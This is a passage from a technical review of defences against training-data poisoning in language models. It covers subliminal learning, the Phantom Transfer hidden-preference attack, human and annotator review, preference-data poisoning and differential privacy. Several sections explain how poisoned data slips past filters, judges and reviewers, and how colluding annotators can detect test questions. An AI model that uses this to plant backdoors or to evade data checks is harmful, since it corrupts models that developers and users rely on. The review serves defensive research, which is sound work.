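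Paraphrasing can remove poison that the developer hasn't found. Another model rewrites every example, which should destroy attacks that depend on exact wording. The paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so it also keeps any poison carried by that meaning. The developer also has to trust the paraphrasing model, because its output becomes the training data.

Draganov and colleagues first tested their filters on existing attacks. On a backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick", the word-frequency filter and the judge each caught 100% of the poison without advance knowledge of the attack. The word-frequency filter flagged none of the clean examples in that dataset, and the judge flagged 6.0%. On a wholly clean dataset, the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the judge flagged 7.8%, which may be an acceptable loss in fine-tuning.

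Reading for meaning had an advantage on other datasets. One contained answers about Israeli dishes that change a model's behaviour more broadly. The word filter caught none of them, even with a clean version of the dataset for comparison, while a judge told about the attack caught them all. Two more datasets hid the answers to multiple-choice questions in a code made of harmless-looking replies. A judge given the codebook removed all 1,035 coded examples from each and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

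Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish concrete triggers from meta-triggers. A concrete trigger is a fixed change to the text, such as inserting the word "BadMagick". A meta-trigger is a property of the whole passage, such as its sentence structure, so ONION has no single word to remove. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, add themes and cues in other languages to the list of known triggers. An attacker can also poison data by deleting examples or parts of them, and none of the filters above could restore the missing text. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied this kind of poisoning.

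### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, and named the effect subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained more than numbers and separators, and trained another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. Clarke and colleagues used the same effect in the number lists that taught a model to answer in German.

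A list of numbers contains no suspicious words for a filter or judge to find. But subliminal learning in its original form works poorly unless the student and teacher start from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proof by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain this. If the two models share their starting parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The proof doesn't cover a student that starts from different parameters. When Cloud and colleagues trained one company's model on numbers generated by another's, the effect almost vanished.

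Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more detailed explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector:

$$v = \text{average of } \big[h(\text{prompt with instruction}) - h(\text{prompt without it})\big],$$

where $h$ gives the activations. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The easiest way for the student to match those numbers is to learn a similar shift, and the love of cats comes with it. Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers. The instruction was still in place, but students trained on the results picked up almost none of the preference.

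Different models represent the same idea in different directions, so the numbers that reveal one model's vector carry little information for another. Adding a model's own vector improved its predictions of text it had written under the instruction. But another model, OLMo, became worse at predicting the first model's numbers when Blank and colleagues added the matching vector to it.

Developers could therefore limit the risk by avoiding data from close relatives of the model they are training, if they have reliable records of which model wrote the data. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves a model's original parameters unchanged, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student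 named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model named them in 8.9%. Most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to work between unrelated models. Their teacher model had a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and wrote very short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. They discarded answers that revealed the preference, and the remaining data appeared only to teach a model to be concise.

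They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 on the data. To measure attack success, they asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on similar data from a teacher without the preference named the target 0.25% of the time. The table covers poisoned data written by Gemma-3. Detection is given as the range across the four targets, and attack success as the average over 16 training runs.

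| Defence | Poison caught | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Discarding 10% of examples at random | About 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, attack unknown | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, with a clean version for comparison | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, attack unknown | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, told the attack and the target | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | – | 36% |

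Discarding examples at random removed more poison than any of the filters did. The word-frequency filter mostly flagged formatting, such as blocks of program code. The judge with no knowledge of the attack flagged a larger share of the clean dataset (7.8%) than of any poisoned one, though it wrote a new description of what to look for each time. Since attack success was higher after random removal than with no defence, differences of about five percentage points between rows probably mean little.

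Paraphrasing was the only defence in the table with a clear average effect, but it was unreliable. It cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Reagan from 76% to 24%, but the model's mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 46% to 52%.

The informed judge did poorly partly because of how Draganov and colleagues made the data. Before the test, they had given the same judge model an explanation of the attack and discarded every answer in which it detected the preference. The defence therefore largely repeated a check that the data had already passed. A determined attacker could filter the data in the same way, so the result is still relevant, but it doesn't show that a stronger judge, or one unavailable to the attacker, would do equally badly.

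Five further defences, all tested on GPT-4.1 Mini, also mostly failed. Attack success ranged from 30% to 82%, depending on the filter and target, after filtering with Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE or Isolation Forest (a general outlier detector). These four filters used representations from a general-purpose text encoder rather than a network trained on the poisoned data, so the experiment doesn't test the first three under the conditions they were designed for.

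The last of the five was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison, which a real developer would almost never have. It had to sort examples into clean data and the four targets. Draganov and colleagues report its accuracy as about 30% in one place and 40% in another, compared with 20% for guessing. Discarding everything it labelled as poison reduced the attack for Stalin, the target it identified best, to 0%, but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

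### Why the data affects unrelated models

GPT-4.1 acquired the hidden preference from data written by Gemma-3, so avoiding text from closely related models would not have prevented this attack. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations from their pretraining data between small choices of wording and framing and particular countries or people. That would help explain why the preference often survived paraphrasing, and it fits their finding that answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, passed on the preference more effectively than answers with little room for choice.

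Steering vectors don't seem to fully explain the effect. Draganov and colleagues used one to make a teacher favour the target, then trained models on its answers without removing open references to the target. This data was less effective than the subtler data from the instructed teacher, and in most settings the trained models named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. They call this result confusing.

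Phantom Transfer may differ from subliminal learning. The number lists used in subliminal learning carry a signal specific to one model, whereas the short English answers used in Phantom Transfer could contain ordinary hints that are too weak to notice in any single example.

### How far the results apply

The main datasets were wholly poisoned. This is realistic if a developer buys a complete dataset from a dishonest supplier, but it disadvantages filters such as Spectral Signatures, which look for an unusual minority and had no clean majority to compare it with.

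Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor dataset in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. Models trained on it favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. The informed judge and paraphrasing also failed to stop this version.

The strength of Phantom Transfer depended on the proportion of poisoned examples in the data, whereas the gibberish backdoor depended on their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by adding plenty of trustworthy data. A filter that removes clean and poisoned examples at the same rate would not help, since discarding 5% of each from the larger mixture would leave 3,800 poisoned examples out of 9,500, which is still 40%.

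The planted behaviour was also mild, and its strength was hard to predict. In a test with 30 public figures as targets, the largest Gemma-3 model named 11 of them at least 10 percentage points more often after training, but it named seven no more often than before. The researchers made another model claim to be smarter than people or other models in 100% of answers, compared with 10% after clean training. They didn't test harder goals such as sabotaging code. They trained the open models with LoRA, so it's unclear whether training all the parameters would produce the same effect.

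The poisoned models also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean answers from Gemma-3 but 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the data. A developer who noticed the low scores might reject the dataset, though the scores wouldn't reveal the hidden preference.

No human reviewers took part. The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, who knew what was in them, but the researchers didn't formally test whether other people would notice a pattern.

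### Questioning the trained models

Draganov and colleagues also tried to detect the attack after training. They asked each model directly about its favourite thing, its loyalties and what it should avoid mentioning, and used another model to judge the answers. The judge flagged a problem in 100% of tests on models with the pro-Reagan preference, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned Gemma-3. It identified Reagan in at most 40% of the tests on any model, so a developer would often have detected a problem without identifying it.

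Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another over several turns, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. On a ten-point scale of how much attention a model needed, it scored the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 and the clean model 6.4. In another test, the researchers supplied the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and had the model finish it. This raised suspicion in 60% of tests on Gemma-3 and 100% on OLMo-2, but also in 40% of tests on the clean model.

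The backdoored models were harder to detect. Direct questioning raised suspicion in 80% of tests on Gemma-3 but in no more than 20% on the other three models, and it never identified the backdoor. The questions didn't mention Reagan, so they did not prompt most of the models to show the preference. The only control in all these tests was one clean Gemma-3, which makes the results for the other models harder to interpret.

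### Looking for a signal across whole datasets

A hint too weak to detect in one example may still be clear across thousands. Suppose a writer normally picks one of two equally good words 50% of the time, and a hidden preference raises this to 52%. Over 10,000 independent choices, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the 2-point difference is four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. To detect the preference this way, the developer still needs to know which word choice to count.

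Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, avoids that problem by comparing several datasets from the same teacher. The developer trains a separate copy of one base model on each dataset and records how its parameters change. Skills such as arithmetic or summarising should vary a lot between datasets, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the parameters by about the same amount each time. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

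$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average parameter change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets.

Suppose a trait contributes 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to the changes from four datasets, and an unrelated skill contributes 1, 2, 6 and 7. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by the variance of its contributions (0.005 for the trait and 6.5 for the skill) gives 200 and about 0.6, so the result points mostly towards the trait.

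The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on ten kinds of data from teacher models with a favourite animal. For each kind, they estimated the preference's direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the parameter change caused by training. This removed the preference without reducing performance on the tasks they measured. They could also identify the animal without guessing it in advance, because moving the model's parameters several times further along the estimated direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

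STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so someone has to examine the result. It also requires several varied datasets from the same teacher and a separate training run for each. Egan and colleagues tested only one model, with LoRA, and left backdoors to future work.

Other researchers look for the signal before any full training run. Egan and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues that examines a dataset's average representation. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that data from a steered teacher produces gradients (the parameter changes that training would make) that correlate with the teacher's steering vector. They suggest using this correlation to audit data. STIFLE and these gradient results come from experiments on subliminal learning, so they may not carry over to Phantom Transfer,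 in which the teacher and student can be unrelated models.

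## Human review of data and labels

A person can see that a stop sign has the wrong label, and can read a paragraph for its meaning as well as for odd words. But people review data slowly, and attackers can design poisoned data to get past them. What reviewers catch also depends on which of four tasks they are doing.

| Task | The reviewer's question | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
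| Checking labels | Does the label fit the example? | False labels | Clean-label poison, and false labels on matters of opinion |
| Reading random samples | Does anything look wrong? | Widespread problems | A few hundred poisons in a large dataset |
| Judging flagged items | Was the filter right? | Visible poison that the filter flagged | Everything the filter passed |
| Approving sources | Should we use this website or supplier? | Unknown or disreputable suppliers | Poison from a trusted supplier, or from a stranger who posts on a trusted site |

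Reviewers can check a label by comparing it with its example, but when they read random samples they have to notice that something is wrong without knowing what to look for.

### How much a reviewer has to read

If $K$ of a dataset's $N$ documents are poisoned and a reviewer draws $n$ of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one poison is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^n.$$

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were equally long, the dataset held about 155 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a reviewer would need to sample about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. Spending a minute on each, which is barely enough to skim 1,680 tokens, would take 31,000 hours, or more than 15 years of full-time work. Each poisoned document began with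 up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, so a reviewer who read only the opening lines could miss the gibberish further down.

Fine-tuning data is much easier to sample. If 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of about 600 has the same 95% chance of including at least one, and reviewing it takes ten hours at the same pace.

In both cases the reviewer reads 1.2% of the dataset. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of $K$ poisons, a reviewer has to read roughly $3/K$ of the dataset, whatever its size. So if the number of poisons an attack needs stays constant as datasets grow, the amount of reading needed to find one grows in proportion to the dataset.

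These figures assume that the sample is random and that the reviewer recognises every poison. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction $d$ of them, the share of the data to read rises to about $3/(Kd)$. At $d = 50\%$, that is 3.7 million pretraining documents or 1,200 fine-tuning examples. At 4.45%, the rate in one of the experiments described below, it is about 41 million documents or 13,400 examples. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the reviewer misses each poison independently. If all the poisons contain the same alteration and people can't see it, reading more of the data won't help.

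A provenance record can narrow the search for poisoned examples. Suppose a developer suspects one contractor, who supplied 1,000 of the 50,000 examples, including all 250 poisoned ones. Reviewing 11 random examples from that contractor is enough for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

### Reviewing what a filter has flagged

A filter can be used to select the examples that people review. The assumptions in the table are that the filter catches 90% of 250 poisoned examples, that it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that review takes a minute per item.

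| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the dataset | 155 million | 50,000 |
| Clean examples flagged | 7.75 million | About 2,490 |
| Poisons flagged | 225 | 225 |
| Share of flagged items that are poison | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Reviewing time | 129,000 hours | 45 hours |

One person could review the fine-tuning examples in little more than a week. The pretraining documents would take about 65 years.

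Reviewing flagged items keeps clean data from being discarded, but it can't find the poisoned items that the filter missed, and a careless reviewer returns some that it caught. If an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned items, the filter catches 900. A reviewer who recognises half of those returns the other 450 to the dataset, which then contains 550 poisoned items. Discarding everything flagged would leave only 100, too few for the gibberish backdoor to work in Souly and colleagues' tests, but it would also remove 5% of the clean data.

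Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, combined automated ranking with human inspection on CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures, then used it to rank 50,000 training pictures, 100 of which were mislabelled poisons. The 300 pictures that fitted the classifier worst included about 20 of the poisons, whereas 300 random pictures would include fewer than one on average. Removing those 20 would leave about 80, and in the same paper about 75 were enough for a very effective backdoor. A developer who spotted the trigger, a black-and-white pattern in the corner, could search for the rest. The researchers inspected the pictures themselves and knew what they had planted, so the experiment doesn't show how well someone without that knowledge would spot the poisons.

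### Poison with correct labels

Those 20 pictures were easy to recognise because their labels were plainly wrong, so Turner and colleagues looked for a backdoor that didn't need false labels. Adding the trigger alone to correctly labelled pictures hardly worked. Even when they altered a quarter of a class's pictures, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

They therefore weakened the pictures' natural features in one of two ways. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other changed the pixels by small amounts chosen to mislead a separate classifier. With 75 poisoned pictures made by the pixel method, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Stronger changes worked better but made the labels less convincing, so the researchers kept the changes small enough that every picture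 they inspected still matched its label.

The trigger can also be faint. In one version of the attack, the attacker puts a barely visible pattern in the training data and uses a bold one on the finished model, so a reviewer of the training data would never see the bold pattern. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the bold one worked almost every time. Turner and colleagues suggest that human inspection may be inherently ineffective against such attacks, but they had no outside participants to test this on.

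### How well people detect poison

Other researchers have measured how well people can spot altered images. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, describe a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture. They explained each attack to 40 people, then showed them 25 traffic signs mixed with 25 altered copies and asked which were genuine. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack that hides a trigger in pictures made by an image generator. In its test, 20 briefed participants tried to pick the one poisoned picture out of five.

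Two studies of code models used only three reviewers each. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), software engineers searched sets of 375 code examples, drawn from data that was 5% poisoned. In *SABER* (2024), graduate students judged programming prompts in which the trigger was a pair of asterisks around an important word, such as "maximum". In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), which tested ordinary text, 34 students chose the least natural of five samples.

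| Study | Easier poison: share caught | Harder poison: share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Patches, overlays, stripes and reflections: 91.3–98.6% | Slight warping: 61.4% |
| *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* | – | Hidden clean-label trigger: 19.8%, against 20% for guessing |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* | Inserted code: 88.9–100% | Changes spread through the program: 4.45% |
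| *SABER* | Older triggers: 85.7–100% | Asterisks around a word: 3.2% |
| *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack* | One type of inserted sentence: 97.1% | Topic as the trigger: much lower |

People did well when the attacker had added something that didn't belong. One engineer noticed the same error-handling statement three times, then used his editor's search function to find the other copies. The harder trigger gave him nothing to search for, because the changes were spread over several parts of each program. The engineers took an average of 44 minutes over the set with the repeated statement and 126 minutes over the set with the harder trigger, or about 7 and 20 seconds per example. In the harder set, about 97% of the examples they flagged were clean. (The paper calls this a false positive rate, but the figures only make sense as a share of the flagged examples.)

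Reviewers can also reject a lot of good data. In the test with warped signs, people wrongly judged 17.4% of the genuine pictures to be altered. At that rate, they would reject about 8,700 of 50,000 clean pictures. But a full review could catch more of the warped pictures than this test suggests, because the participants only judged whether the pictures were genuine. The attack also gives the warped pictures false labels, and checking the labels could reveal many of them.

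All these tests were easier than real review because participants knew they were looking for poison and poison was common. In the five-choice tests, one example in five was poisoned. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes a more realistic task, deciding whether to accept each picture as training data, but half of its 50 pictures were poisoned. In the fine-tuning example above, the rate is one in 200, and reviewers who rarely see poison may stop expecting it.

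Most of the groups were also small. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) presents its 20 participants as a substantial improvement on two earlier studies, which had six and three. According to *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), a realistic test would require hiding the poisons in a full training set of over 67,000 sentences at the rate a real attack would use, asking people to clean the dataset, and counting both the poisons they miss and the clean sentences they reject. The paper describes its own expert audit as too small and too heavily poisoned to support statistical claims. None of the studies described here ran such a test or measured how well people review long pretraining documents, preference labels or sources.

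Describing an attack as "stealthy" doesn't show that a person would overlook the poison. Fendley and colleagues point out that some researchers use the word for attacks that need few poisoned samples or leave accuracy on clean data unchanged.

### Asking several annotators

Developers often pay several people to label the same example and keep the majority's answer. If three annotators each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently and with only two labels to choose from, the majority is wrong with probability

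$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%.$$

Majority voting works well against carelessness and against one dishonest annotator grouped with two honest ones. It fails when dishonest annotators coordinate. Suppose 10% of a large pool collude, and the developer assigns three people at random to each of 50,000 examples. Colluders would hold a majority on 2.8% of the examples, or 1,400. Using five annotators per example would reduce that to about 430, and using seven would reduce it to about 140, but seven would require paying for 350,000 labels.

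Colluders who control only the labels need a trigger that already occurs in the examples. If one example in ten contains the word they want to use, controlling the labels on 1,400 examples lets them attach a false label to that word about 140 times. Someone who also writes the examples can insert the trigger directly.

Hidden test questions are another common check. The developer mixes in examples with known answers and drops annotators who get too many wrong. An annotator who falsifies 2% of labels at random has a 36% chance of answering 50 such questions perfectly, the same as an honest annotator who makes mistakes 2% of the time. An attacker who falsifies labels only on examples containing the trigger will pass every test that doesn't contain it. Colluding annotators can also identify tests by comparing the questions they received. If a developer gives everyone the same test questions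 but sends each ordinary example to only three people, any question that more than three colluders received is probably a test.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more refined method in 1979 that estimates each annotator's reliability without known answers. It describes each annotator $j$ by a table of probabilities, where the entry $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the chance that the annotator gives label $l$ when the true label is $k$.

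1. Start with the majority's answer for each example.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those answers to estimate the annotator's table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

For example $i$, the probability that the true label is $k$ is proportional to

$$p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_{ij}},$$

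where $p_k$ is the share of examples whose true label is $k$, and $l_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave.

Suppose spam and legitimate emails are equally common. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time label an email "spam", while one who is right 95% of the time labels it "legitimate". The weight for "legitimate" is $0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.152$, and the weight for "spam" is $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$. The method therefore gives an 89% probability that the email is legitimate, even though most of the annotators labelled it "spam".

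The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and that each is equally reliable on all examples with the same true label. Colluders break both assumptions by labelling everything honestly except their chosen targets. If two colluders have estimated accuracies of 98% and their honest colleague has 90%, the method assigns a probability of 99.6% to their false label. This weighting makes the attack harder to catch, because a developer who sends only uncertain examples to an expert would not send this one. Having a trusted person recheck a random sample of the confident answers would help, subject to the sampling limits above.

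### When raters poison preference data

In preference training, annotators compare two responses and choose the better one. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest annotator can poison the data just by choosing the worse response, so the attacker may be someone the developer relies on for quality control.

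*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises two 2024 studies of this. In one, RankPoison, Wang and colleagues flipped selected preferences to teach a model to write longer responses. Its answers became noticeably longer without much loss of alignment on other prompts. They also made a backdoor version, in which the model wrote unusually long answers only when a prompt began with a trigger word.

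PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, covers attacks that make a model mention particular content, such as a brand or a politician, and attacks that, when a trigger is present, make it worse in some respect, such as helpfulness. Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preferences and the effect on the model. Abbas and colleagues take this to mean that a small increase in poison can change the outputs disproportionately. The backdoors also responded to variations of the trigger that had not appeared in training, so a developer who searched for one exact phrase would miss other phrases that activate them.

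False preferences are harder to check than false labels because honest people disagree. Suppose two honest raters choose different responses in 25% of comparisons, and an attacker reverses 5% of his choices. His rate of disagreement with an honest colleague rises only to

$$0.95 \times 25\% + 0.05 \times 75\% = 27.5\%.$$

With 1,000 shared comparisons, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000, the difference would be almost six standard errors and hard to dismiss as chance. But few developers would want to pay two people to make the same 10,000 comparisons, and honest raters with unusual tastes would also look suspicious. A narrower test might need less data if the developer guessed the attacker's aim. For instance, a rater carrying out an attack like RankPoison should choose the longer response more often than colleagues do.

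### Human review against each kind of attack

Human review works best against broad poisoning with false labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 emails with 1,000 flipped labels, checking 100 at random should turn up about ten errors, enough to reveal the problem. Fixing it would mean rechecking every label, which at ten seconds per email would take about 28 hours. That is feasible for a dataset of that size but not for web-scale data.

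Whether human review catches a backdoor depends largely on whether the planted behaviour is visible in the training examples. Abbas and colleagues used a dialect, African American Vernacular English, as a trigger and paired it with toxic responses. Poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data made a small Llama model markedly more toxic in reply to prompts in that dialect. A reviewer would probably reject the toxic responses without realising that the dialect was the trigger. Gibberish and mislabelled road signs are also easy to reject if someone looks at them. Reviewers have much less reason to reject harmless-looking answers that pass on a hidden preference.

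Checking labels does not help against clean-label attacks. Looking for the alteration may not help either, since participants in the 2026 image study did no better than chance even after a briefing on typical triggers. Approving sources is the only task that doesn't require reviewers to spot the alteration, but vetting every domain in LAION-400M would take about 93,000 hours at one minute per domain.

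## Differential privacy and limits on each example's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the model. Poisoned records stay in the data, but nobody has to identify them, as filters and reviewers must. Researchers developed the idea to protect people's data. If a hospital's model would be much the same without a particular patient's record, it can't reveal much about that patient. By the same reasoning, an attacker who controls only that record can't change the model much.

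### The definition

The guarantee concerns probabilities, so training has to include some randomness. Write $M(D)$ for the model that training produces from dataset $D$. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S) + \delta.$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets the main limit, and $\delta$ adds a tiny allowance. Suppose $S$ is the set of models with a working backdoor, and training on clean data produces one in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Ignoring $\delta$, one poisoned record can raise that rate to at most 1.1 in 1,000 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 7.4 in 1,000 if $\varepsilon = 2$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the formula gives an upper bound of 22, which doesn't limit the probability because no probability can exceed 1.

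### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary gradient descent, the training software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction in parameter space that would increase the model's loss on that example fastest. It then moves the parameters a small distance against the average gradient. DP-SGD adds two operations, clipping and noise. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, write the step as

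$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/c)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{|b|}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2c^2I)\Big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $|b|$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The clipping norm $c$ is the maximum length a gradient may have, and the noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the amount of random noise relative to $c$.

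Suppose a model has two parameters, and a batch contains three clean examples and one poison. The clipping norm is 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Clean | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Clean | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | (0, 0.8) |
| Poison | (−6, −8) | 10 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Sum | (−5.1, −6.8) | | (0.3, 0.4) |

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the software adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each component of the sum. If it draws 0.1 and −0.2, the sum becomes (0.4, 0.2). Dividing by four gives (0.1, 0.05), so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameters change by (−0.01, −0.005). Without clipping or noise, they would have changed by (0.1275, 0.17), because the one poisoned example would have reversed the step computed from the clean examples.

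The guarantee requires both clipping and noise. An unclipped gradient could be large enough to overwhelm any fixed amount of noise, and even a clipped gradient would have an exact effect on the parameters if no noise were added. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, so the final $\varepsilon$ depends on the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the dataset in each batch. DP-SGD is also slow because it has to compute the length of every example's gradient, whereas ordinary training needs only the batch's average gradient.

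### How the guarantee weakens with more poison

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used the definition of differential privacy to bound what an attacker can achieve with $k$ poisoned records. Their attacker knows all the data and the training method, but can't predict the random noise. Let the nonnegative function $C(\theta)$ measure how far model $\theta$ is from what the attacker wants, and let $J(D)$ be its average over the randomness in training on $D$. The attacker replaces $D$ with a poisoned dataset $\tilde D$ chosen to minimise $J(\tilde D)$.

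Take $\delta = 0$ and one poisoned record. For any threshold $a$, the models whose cost exceeds $a$ form a set, so the definition applies to them:

$$P\big(C(M(D))>a\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(C(M(\tilde D))>a\big).$$

The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral of these probabilities over all $a \ge 0$. Integrating both sides therefore gives $J(D) \le e^{\varepsilon}J(\tilde D)$, or $J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}J(D)$. An attacker who poisons $k$ records can make the changes one at a time, and each costs another factor of $e^{-\varepsilon}$:

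$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D).$$

Suppose the cost is 1 if the finished model resists a backdoor and 0 if it has one, and that a model trained on clean data always resists. The average cost is then the probability that the model resists, and the bound gives the lowest value it can take. For $\varepsilon = 2$:

| Poisoned records | Lower limit on the chance that the model resists |
|---|---|
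| 1 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 0.0000002% |
| 250 | About 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ % |

These figures show only that the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack with ten poisons; the attack could still fail. To guarantee at least an even chance of resisting 250 poisons, the developer would need $\varepsilon \le \ln 2 / 250$, or about 0.003.

For a handful of poisoned examples, the definition can give a tighter limit than the table. If clean training produces the backdoor once in a million runs, six poisoned examples at $\varepsilon = 2$ can raise that probability to at most 16%. With seven, the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out.

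DP-SGD has a $\delta$ above zero, which weakens the bound further. For costs between 0 and 1, Ma and colleagues prove that

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\Big(J(D)+\frac{\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\Big)-\frac{\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

and with enough poisons the right-hand side falls to zero.

Ma and colleagues also attacked small private models. On a synthetic dataset of 317 points with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing ten points had little effect, but the attacks became steadily more effective as the number rose from 20 to 100. On medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients, they pushed a private classifier towards labelling ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attacks never did as much damage as the bound allows. The bound may overstate the possible damage, since it doesn't account for how a particular model learns, or the attacks may have been too weak.

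The protection also depends on what counts as one record. For a language model, a record may be a sequence, which is a fixed-length stretch of text. The training software splits a longer document into several sequences and clips each one's gradient separately, so the document can influence the model several times. With 1,000-token sequences, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, would count as at least 500 records. A guarantee covering whole documents, or everything from one contributor, would fix this but generally reduce accuracy more.

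### Clipping, noise or privacy

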